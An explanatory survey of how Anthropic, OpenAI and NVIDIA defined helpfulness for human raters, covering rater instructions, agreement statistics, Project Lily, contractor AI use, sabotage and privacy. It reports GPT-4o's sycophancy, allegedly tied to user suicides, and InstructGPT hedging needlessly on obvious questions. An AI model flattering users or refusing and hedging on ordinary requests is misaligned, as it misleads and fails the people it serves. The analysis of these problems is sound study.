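1. The crowdworker asked the model for help with any task that could be done in text. Anthropic's suggestions included explaining a legal contract, giving a recipe for cherry tart and comforting a parent whose daughter had left for college.
2. The interface displayed two replies, A and B, which came from one model or from two different ones.
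3. The crowdworker clicked one of a row of buttons that recorded both the choice and its strength. The small A and B in the middle were for replies that seemed about equally good.
4. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Unlike Sun and colleagues' raters, these crowdworkers judged replies to their own requests. This partly addresses Finch and Choi's worry that an outsider can't tell how satisfied the person in the conversation was. But many of the requests were probably invented for the job, and someone who asks for a cherry tart recipe without planning to bake one won't find out that the oven temperature was wrong.

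Before training, Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. A slight preference for the short necklace reply would therefore have had no effect on the chatbot, while a moderate preference would have counted as much as that of a crowdworker who thought the long list was useless.

Anthropic collected harmlessness judgements in a separate task, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair.

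### How much the instructions left open

*HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted by the GitHub user jareddk, contains the page of instructions that Askell and colleagues' crowdworkers saw. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert" and to choose the most helpful and honest response. It warned them that the AI might make up facts and website addresses, and that "lying isn't helpful". The page did not define "helpful".

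Askell and colleagues did give their own view of helpfulness in a few brief notes. They wrote that a helpful AI should clearly attempt the task, be as concise as possible, ask relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information, and ideally redirect ill-informed requests. In an appendix they set a more demanding standard, that the assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. They acknowledged that this leaves open whether to go by people's preferences, the preferences they would have after reflection, or their wellbeing.

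For the 2022 project, Anthropic also linked to a longer page of instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called an invented price of $317 a terrible response. It praised a reply in which the assistant admitted to having no live prices but guessed a few hundred dollars from the distance. It also approved of the assistant simply saying that it couldn't search the internet and so couldn't help, but ranked this reply lower. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, that last reply would be unhelpful. Anthropic also advised that a user in a difficult personal situation might want empathy, while one with a practical question probably wants a concise answer without irrelevant questions.

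The crowdworkers had a fair amount of guidance on honesty and directness, but much less on how thorough a reply should be when the user hasn't said, which is the problem in the necklace example. Researchers also talked to their regular crowdworkers every day on Slack and discussed difficult cases as they came up.

This is close to the mixture that Röttger and colleagues warn against. If a crowdworker chose a reply with an invented statistic, the choice could reflect a sincere preference or a failure to follow the instructions, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, avoided this ambiguity by telling raters that "helpful" meant whichever answer they personally found more useful, which they rated on a scale from 1 to 8.

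Crowdworkers also didn't always apply the rules they were given. Anthropic had warned them about made-up websites, but Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch, but the researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking.

### Who the crowd was, and how far it agreed with the researchers

Bai and colleagues started with US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and assessed the workers by how sophisticated and varied their writing was. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well. They never removed anyone for disagreeing with the researchers' choices.

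They later worked with a regular group of about 30, half from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Anthropic could pay the Upwork freelancers by the hour, but it paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. Of the 28 regulars who answered a survey, 20 had a college degree, 19 were white, and none was 55 or older.

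The researchers then judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, this is a kappa of about 0.26, assuming that A and B won about equally often. Bai and colleagues describe the 63% as poor compared with similar projects. Some of the disagreement may arise because the crowdworkers had taken part in the conversations and the researchers were reading them. The sample also came from a pool that included harmlessness comparisons, so the 63% doesn't measure agreement on helpfulness alone. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full data.

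That reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although its final training was on crowdworkers' choices. This may be because the model learns what many choices have in common, so one person's mistakes partly cancel another's. Anthropic had also trained it beforehand on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which may have helped. Anthropic's researchers also wrote a separate set of about 200 comparisons in which they considered one reply clearly better, and the model picked that reply 86% of the time.

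Errors that crowdworkers share don't cancel out. The model's worst error on the researchers' set was on a question about how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested Google. The other reply was a fluent explanation with mistakes, including the claim that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The model strongly preferred the fluent reply. Bai and colleagues concluded that once errors are subtle enough, human feedback stops penalizing them properly.

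### The case for leaving the term undefined

Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether a training method worked, so they needed judgements that a model could learn from. It mattered less whether these reflected the best possible idea of helpfulness. They said they were avoiding the question of how a chatbot released to the public should behave, and that researchers shouldn't settle it alone. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a dataset for that purpose.

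They also left helpfulness to the raters because, they argued, human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. For example, someone may see at once that a condolence letter has the wrong tone but be unable to give a rule for it. A definition would direct raters towards the criteria its writers had been able to put into words. Sun and colleagues' final question had a similar weakness, since crowdworkers could only answer it with criteria they were able to name.

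Askell and colleagues thought that a broad definition could even help with measurement, because people would test a model in many different ways. People wouldn't think to ask for help with a grieving friend, for example, if the definition covered only restaurant bookings.

Finally, Bai and colleagues argued that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" might be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. The reward model's results give this some support. But crowds usually judge well because they contain many independent people, and most of this data came from a few dozen people at most, many of whom discussed hard cases with the researchers on the same Slack channel. Their shared tastes could easily be mistaken for a general idea of helpfulness, which is why Kirk and colleagues object to leaving words like "helpful" undefined.

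The lack of a definition also makes raters' work harder to check. Companies often compare raters' answers with "golden" labels that researchers have prepared, but here every conversation was different. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices instead. They found that people who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the two replies were harder to tell apart. Dropping the raters with the lowest scores would have removed some who had the most interesting conversations.

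Simple instructions may also have hidden differences between models. In Askell and colleagues' comparisons, crowdworkers preferred larger models to smaller ones up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but hardly preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one. The researchers didn't believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the simple instructions and the incentive to finish quickly.

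Leaving "helpful" undefined was reasonable for Anthropic's purpose in 2022, and crowdworkers judged the resulting models clearly better than their predecessors. Ratings collected this way are a weaker basis for deciding how a widely used chatbot should behave, because someone still has to choose which of the crowdworkers' preferences to keep and can't do so from the data alone.

### Anthropic's account since 2026

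Anthropic kept using human judgements of helpfulness after it began replacing human judgements of harmlessness with AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which tested this change, still started from models trained on human comparisons for helpfulness.

The company now has a long written account of what it means by the word. It appears in the document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's behaviour, published in January 2026 by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*. Helpfulness there is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should instead weigh five things:

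| Consideration | Example |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options |
| Final goals | Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs |
| Background desiderata, meaning unstated standards | The user probably doesn't want the code in a different programming language |
| Autonomy | If the user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it their way |
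| Wellbeing | If the user says their boss will fire them over the bug, Claude might consider whether to address the stress |

Askell and Carlsmith say that users might not mention the unstated standards even if asked about their goals. That fits the 2022 argument that people can recognize a good reply more easily than describe one. The constitution also generally favours good judgement over strict rules.

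The two approaches treat wellbeing differently. In 2022, a reply counted as more helpful if the crowdworker preferred it on the spot. Under the constitution, a reply that the user likes can still be unhelpful, for instance if it flatters them or encourages a dependence that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. A rater who has just read two replies has little way of knowing which one would leave a user better off in a year. The constitution describes how Claude should behave and isn't a guideline for raters, so someone would have to turn its five considerations into questions before raters could use them.

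### Asking the same people twice

Researchers who leave "helpful" undefined still have to choose a format for the question, so the question isn't neutral. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested how much the format matters in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people judge the same replies in two ways.

Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course at the University of Birmingham, who had an hour of training. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" and deliberately didn't explain the word, although the training examples touched on helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts.

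Each student judged about 40 conversations. In one task they rated every reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both replies, picked A, B or neither, and said whether the winner was a little or much better. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order. Two students judged each item.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement:

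$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which one rater gave score $i$ and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the gap, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. The result was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, which were scored from −2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better). This experiment doesn't support the common assumption among researchers that comparisons give cleaner data.

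The more surprising result came from checking each student against themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev subtracted one reply's rating from the other's to get an implied preference, cut off gaps larger than two points, and set the results beside the student's direct comparisons. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. The verdicts, meaning A, B or neither, compare as follows:

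| Whose verdicts | Same verdict | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both using single ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both using comparisons | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, ratings against comparisons | 60% | 0.50 |

Students disagreed with themselves across formats about as often as they disagreed with each other, though by kappa they were somewhat more consistent with themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as the weaker of the two, but by kappa this holds only after they leave out the items with the largest disagreements. Bansal and colleagues had also found that the winner by ratings often differs from the winner by comparisons. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same students did both tasks, so a change of raters can't explain the difference.

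One conversation in the data illustrates how this might arise. A user insists on stealing a car. One reply says that stealing is illegal and dangerous and suggests a taxi app, and the other says that the law exists for a reason. A student who sees them separately may give both a 4 for refusing. Side by side, both replies refuse, so the taxi app may decide which one the student prefers. Someone rating a single reply judges whether it is good enough by their own standard, while comparing two replies draws attention to whatever differs between them, which in the necklace example would be length.

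Raters also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of single ratings and 13% of comparisons. The two ambiguous sets had an overlap of 0.25, on a measure where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of that size would overlap by about 0.11, so some items were difficult in both formats, but not many. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

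That conclusion may be too strong, because some of the mismatch may come from how people use scales. If a strict student gives two replies a 1 and a 2, and a lenient one gives them a 4 and a 5, their ratings of each reply are three points apart, so the item counts as ambiguous. Yet both students think the second reply is better and would agree in a comparison.

The experiment also didn't have any students repeat a task, so it couldn't measure how consistent their answers were. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and this inconsistency lowers any correlation between formats. If students' scores on a repeat had a correlation of 0.7 with their first scores, the standard correction would raise the correlation between formats from 0.55 to $0.55/0.7 = 0.79$, which would mean the formats measure closely related things. If the correlation on a repeat were only 0.55, the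 corrected figure would be 1, and inconsistency could explain the whole gap between formats.

Two judgements give little information about an item. If the public were evenly divided over a pair of replies, two randomly chosen raters would still agree half the time, and the pair would look uncontroversial. If 80% preferred A, two raters would disagree 32% of the time, and the pair would look contested. An item could therefore move in or out of the ambiguous set by chance, which would reduce the overlap even if the format made no difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried pooling all four judgements of each item, two from each format, but overall agreement barely changed and the ambiguous items still had no clear answer.

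The students were also a narrow group, and they were judging other people's conversations. Computer scientists may be quicker than most users to spot an invented fact, or more patient with a technical answer. Their "quality" scores also didn't measure helpfulness alone. In half of the items, someone had been trying to get the model to misbehave, and a student could reasonably give a high score to a reply that refused to help.

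## OpenAI's written instructions for contractors, from InstructGPT to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was more prescriptive than Anthropic. It wrote down what raters should count as helpful and chose raters partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early account of this approach. It describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

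OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The contractors saw four to nine replies to each request. They scored each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it failed to follow the instruction), and then ranked the replies from best to worst, with ties allowed. About four fifths of these requests came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote the rest.

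Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since ranking nine replies without ties produces 36 of them. But the comparisons aren't independent, because a contractor who misreads the request may get most of them wrong.

### Three definitions and a rule for conflicts

For the final evaluation of the models, OpenAI told contractors to check that replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word separately:

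| Criterion | Definition | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The reply follows the user's intention and helps them with their task | Writing clearly; answering the question the user meant to ask; not rambling or repeating the question |
| Truthful | The reply is accurate and doesn't mislead | Adding no invented details to a summary; correcting a question that rests on a false premise |
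| Harmless | The reply doesn't harm people, property, the environment or important institutions | Treating people with respect; giving no bad real-world advice |

Under OpenAI's definition, being "overly long" makes a reply less helpful, whereas Sun and colleagues' definition didn't cover length. A contractor comparing the two necklace replies would still have to decide whether 356 words is too many. OpenAI also told contractors not to assume that the user was American, so "football" shouldn't automatically mean the American game. It approved of asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, as long as the reply explains what is confusing. This is narrower than Sun and colleagues' rule, which also rewards asking about a missing detail when the request is clear.

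With truthfulness as a separate criterion, a contractor can record that a reply is helpful but false. The contractor then needs to know which matters more. OpenAI's answer was that in most cases the more truthful and harmless reply should win. The more helpful reply should win only if it met three conditions:

1. It is much more helpful than the other reply.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
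3. The task isn't in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. One reply gives full instructions but includes a wrong date for the invention of baking soda. The other is accurate but gives little advice beyond acting quickly. The first reply meets all three conditions, so the contractor should prefer it. If the user had asked how to take a medicine and the fuller reply had contained a small error, the contractor should prefer the accurate reply, because medical advice is high-stakes.

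The rule lets contractors decide what counts as "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that contractors ask themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The answer depends on their own preferences, so the instructions give the least guidance in the cases where contractors are most likely to disagree.

Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Contractors could answer these from the text alone, though the new questions cover only part of what "harmful" means.

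### A different priority in training

OpenAI told the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that rule, they might well have preferred the fuller reply about the medicine. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

The researchers trained the model on one priority and tested it on another. They explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would probably have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for later work. Which requests a model should refuse depends on the application, since toxic text can be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. A model taught to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

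Because of this decision, the InstructGPT models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Even so, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This result is more convincing because the evaluation used the stricter priority, so contractors weren't simply rewarding the model for what it had learned to do. It supports the training method as a whole but gives little evidence about the definitions, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a second model on ratings from people without the instructions. They called for more study of how different instructions affect the data.

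OpenAI's researchers suspected that one instruction had caused a problem. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning that a reply should admit uncertainty. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would probably explode. Contractors may have rewarded cautious replies so consistently that the model learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious. If so, the problem arose because contractors followed the instruction, and a high score for agreement among them wouldn't have revealed it.

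During the project, the researchers also rewrote confusing passages in the instructions and revised their questions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. Prescriptive guidelines should improve this way, but it means early and late ratings measure slightly different things.

### Choosing contractors who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI screened candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
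2. Candidates ranked several replies by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. Candidates wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. They couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so they used the fourth test to assemble a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas.

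Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers. Its first two tests fit what Coyne calls extension, while OpenAI used the fourth to treat raters as a source of evidence. The tests are compatible, but a candidate who noticed something offensive that the researchers had missed would have lost marks on the first test, even though the fourth was meant to find people with that knowledge.

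The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a held-out group from the same suppliers that produced no training data and didn't go through the screening. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. If each reply in a pair is equally likely to win and there are no ties, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

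The unscreened group therefore agreed more than the screened one, by more than the statistical error. This doesn't show that screening did harm, because the held-out raters may have seen more pairs with an obvious winner. Most of the training comparisons were between replies from similar models, while an evaluation that includes the original GPT-3 has more of these easy pairs, on which raters would agree more often whatever their skill. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that screening made the ratings more consistent.

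To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. The agreement rate describes the contractors as a group, but most comparisons had no second judgment that could reveal a disagreement or a mistake.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim to have trained the model on human values in general. They wrote that it had learned the preferences of a particular group, under particular instructions, in a paid job. They identified several influences:

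- The contractors ranked the replies. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a summary for the public, also mentions feedback on specific examples and informal conversations.
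- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests that contractors ranked replies to. What they wanted could differ from what their own users wanted, for instance if a customer wanted people to spend as long as possible on its platform.
- OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, so they came disproportionately from its own networks.

The researchers ran two checks on whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its training contractors. In the first, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training contractors did. In the second, the researchers split the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of the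 choices made by the group left out.

Both results suggest that contractors in the pool largely shared the same preferences. The results can't show how far the wider public shares those preferences, because everyone in both tests came from the same suppliers. Kirk and colleagues' worry about small groups of raters still applies, though OpenAI at least published enough of its instructions for outsiders to dispute them.

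Ouyang and colleagues also questioned whether averaging preferences is the right aim. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight. They thought it impossible to satisfy everyone with one model, and considered building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

### Project Lily

By 2026, OpenAI was using contractors to judge replies to the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users. The journalist Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media described one such programme, using leaked instruction guides, internal messages and examples of real conversations. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work, which has three stages:

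1. The contractor reads a real user's message, sometimes with the whole conversation around it.
2. The contractor summarises what they think the user is asking ChatGPT to do.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated.

According to one of the guides, an excellent reply should understand what the user intends, give useful and accurate help, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. The 2022 definition of helpful also began with the user's intention and included clear writing, but its examples didn't mention warmth.

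The guides also include instructions meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. Cox connects these instructions to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model whose sycophancy, according to several lawsuits, contributed to users' suicides. Users may like sycophantic replies, so a rater who picks the more pleasant reply could make the problem worse. OpenAI therefore has good reason to give contractors a rule instead of relying on their immediate preferences.

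Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of the 404 Media report, gives more detail about the rules. Contractors check whether the reply answers the user and look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT mustn't describe itself as if it were human. It may write that it found some information, but it may not begin a cooking tip with "as a chef" or tell an unhappy user "I know what that's like".

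Such phrases are easy to spot, so raters can probably apply this rule more consistently than a general request for honesty. Judging warmth is harder. If a user writes that their dog has died, claiming to have lost a dog too breaks the rule, but listing the stages of grief may seem cold. Contractors have to decide how much sympathy is appropriate, and they may reasonably disagree.

According to Tech Times UK, one reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. The reviewer also called the work "very rote", although it reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. One complaint doesn't show how common the contradictions were. If they were common, two careful contractors could reach opposite answers by following different rules, and researchers would see only a low agreement score.

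Contractors also reportedly don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, even though the guide asks for accurate help. Other teams may check facts, but a high rating from Project Lily isn't evidence that a reply is true.

### What the written summary adds

The second stage addresses a problem that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Their contractors hadn't written the requests, so they might misunderstand what the user wanted. Contractors marked the intention as unclear in about 8% of the requests used for testing, and the researchers told them to skip requests that were very unclear. In other cases, a contractor could confidently misread the request, and the ranking would not show the error.

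A written summary records how the contractor understood the request. Suppose two contractors judge the necklace replies. One prefers the long list and the other prefers the short answer. Their summaries might look like this:

| Summary by the contractor who chose the long list | Summary by the contractor who chose the short answer | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants help thinking through the choice | The user wants a quick recommendation | They read the request differently |
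| The user wants a quick recommendation | The user wants a quick recommendation | They have different standards, or one made a mistake |

If contractors disagree about a response because they read the request differently, OpenAI could show them more of the conversation or teach ChatGPT to ask what the user meant. If they agree about the request but still disagree about the response, OpenAI may need a clearer rule about length. The two kinds of disagreement would look identical in the ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that ambiguous requests cause some of the disagreements between raters.

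Writing the summary before reading the replies may also help. A contractor who reads the replies first may adopt the interpretation behind the most fluent one. Writing the summary first commits them to one interpretation, which they can use to judge every reply. A supervisor can also check the summary, and one that misses the point is easier to spot than a questionable score.

But the summary is still a guess, and if every contractor makes the same wrong guess, they will agree with each other and the user will still be unhappy. The summary may also omit why the user asked, which often determines whether a reply helps. And if a request has two plausible meanings, a single summary may force the contractor to choose one when the best reply would cover both. Researchers have tested in separate experiments whether raters judge better when they know the user's need.

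By contrast, Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 knew what they had asked for, but they had probably made up many of the requests.

### Raters who used AI, and one who chose badly on purpose

These methods all depend on contractors giving their own honest judgements. A week after the first report, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described contractors who had used AI instead and been fired for it. Cox's report covers several OpenAI projects, some with more than ten thousand contractors, so it doesn't establish how common the problem was in Project Lily.

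Three contractors working on OpenAI projects told Cox that reviewers were told not to use AI. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

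A rating may still be sound if the contractor chose the best reply and only used AI to tidy up the critique. But if AI chose the reply, the rating measures a model's preferences but is recorded as a human's. Training on such ratings could reinforce habits that human raters were supposed to correct, such as AI-speak.

Agreement scores might not reveal that contractors are using a chatbot to judge replies, and might even hide it. If ten contractors paste the same two replies into the same chatbot, they will probably get similar answers and so appear consistent.

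OpenAI's projects therefore use a second layer of contractors, who review the work of the first. According to a leaked document, these reviewers must not use AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable, and should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Clues to AI use include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Reviewers also mustn't tell contractors why they are suspected, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

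A single clue isn't enough to identify contractors who use AI. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 contractors use AI, and that 80% of them and 5% of everyone else use dashes heavily. Reviewers who relied on dashes alone would flag 40 AI users and about 48 honest contractors, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. If reviewers also required a second, independent clue that was just as informative, they would flag 32 AI users and two or three honest contractors.

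Real clues aren't fully independent, though. An experienced writer may work quickly and use a lot of dashes. The secrecy rule makes false suspicions harder to correct, because a contractor who doesn't know what looked suspicious can't easily offer an innocent explanation. Reviewers also depend largely on written comments, so they could miss someone who lets AI pick the better response but writes the comment themselves.

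A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose replies at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. This person had worked for various AI companies, which the report doesn't name, and wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating replies too.

That doubt is partly justified. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B. If a tenth of all raters reverse their honest choice, the share choosing A becomes

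$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Reply A is still clearly preferred, but under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. If the same tenth chose at random, the share choosing A would be 0.77 and the gap 1.21. One saboteur among hundreds would have a far smaller effect on the average. But if only one person judges each pair, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons, the data include every reversed choice and no second judgment of that pair to contradict it.

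When several people judge the same replies, a persistent saboteur is easier to detect than a contractor who relies on AI. In this example, two honest raters would agree 68% of the time, while an honest rater and someone who always reverses their choice would agree 32% of the time. Someone who sabotages only an occasional pair would be much harder to distinguish from a person with unusual tastes.

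### Real conversations and privacy

Because Project Lily uses real conversations, contractors may read things users thought were private. Cox reports that some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which describes what the user has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. Someone who worked with the conversations told Cox they didn't think users knew about this.

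OpenAI replied that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. In its description of the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. One of the guides tells contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information, but they have already seen the information by then. Tech Times UK adds that OpenAI's policy allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access users' content under confidentiality requirements, and that users can opt out of having their conversations used to improve its models.

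The objection is mainly about consent, so a better filter would only partly answer it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used requests from a testing page where customers repeatedly saw a notice that the company might train models on their data. OpenAI also said that its human annotators removed personal information from the requests, so people were already reading such information in 2022. But someone experimenting on a page with that notice has more warning than someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist and has never opened its privacy settings.

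Other companies face the same objection. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. In Fortune (2025), a Meta spokesperson said the company limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some on personalisation projects.

That exception reflects a conflict between privacy and accurate ratings. A contractor can't judge whether advice about a visa was helpful if the filter has removed the user's nationality, or whether a reply was suitably warm without knowing what the user is going through. Removing more detail protects the user but makes the contractor guess more about what the user needed. Opting out protects users more than filtering does, but it may change which requests contractors see, because people with sensitive problems have the most reason to opt out.

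## NVIDIA's HelpSteer, which scores helpfulness alongside other attributes

OpenAI gave its contractors a rule for weighing helpfulness against truth, but their rankings don't show how they weighed the two. For its HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA had raters score each reply for overall helpfulness and separately for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer* that raters often prefer longer replies, perhaps because these contain more relevant information. A reward model trained only on which reply won may therefore learn to reward length itself. The extra scores were added to address this problem. With a separate score for verbosity, the model has a chance to learn that a long reply won because it was accurate.

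### What the numbers mean

All five scales run from 0 to 4, and each step has a written description, known as an anchor. Without anchors, one rater's 3 might mean "good" and another's "mediocre". The table shortens the anchors for the bottom, middle and top of each scale:

| Attribute | What raters judge | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the reply is overall | Misses the essence of the request | Helps partly but misses the user's overall goal in some way | Fits the spirit of the request completely |
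| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the reply covers everything asked for | All wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | A mix of right and wrong information | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Whether the reply is clear, consistent and free of repetition | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or inconsistent | Perfectly clear and consistent |
| Complexity | How sophisticated the language is | A child could understand it | Suits someone who finished high school | An expert could have written it |
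| Verbosity | How long the reply is, given what the user would expect | As concise as possible | Average length | Particularly long or detailed |

A higher score means a better reply on the first three scales, but on the last two it only describes the reply. A reply can score 4 for verbosity because it repeats itself or because it is full of "rich and insightful detail". If a rater gave the 356-word necklace reply a 4 for verbosity, only their helpfulness score could show whether they liked the length.

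HelpSteer's correctness score depends on whether a response is complete as well as whether it is true. In one of the worked examples for raters, a user wants a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the reply just copies the first sentence. That sentence is accurate, and the reply scores 4 for coherence because it is perfectly clear. But it leaves out most of what the user needed, so it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

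### Raters, checks and agreement

About 200 people in the US scored the 37,120 replies in the first dataset. NVIDIA hired them through Scale AI, which had also supplied contractors for InstructGPT. They had to show they were proficient in English and take a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample replies. At least two people reviewed each annotation, but only one rater scored each reply, so the researchers could not measure how much raters agreed on the attributes.

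*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) collected at least three ratings of each reply. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the reply. About 1,000 raters took part, again all in the US. Raters scored two replies to the same request back to back, so that they could adjust one score in light of the other.

Agreement among raters was low at first, so the researchers and Scale AI clarified difficult points in the guideline, such as how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear. They removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings of each reply. Finally, they dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of all the ratings from the dataset.

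The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa:

| Attribute | At first | After clearer guidance, checks and selection | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
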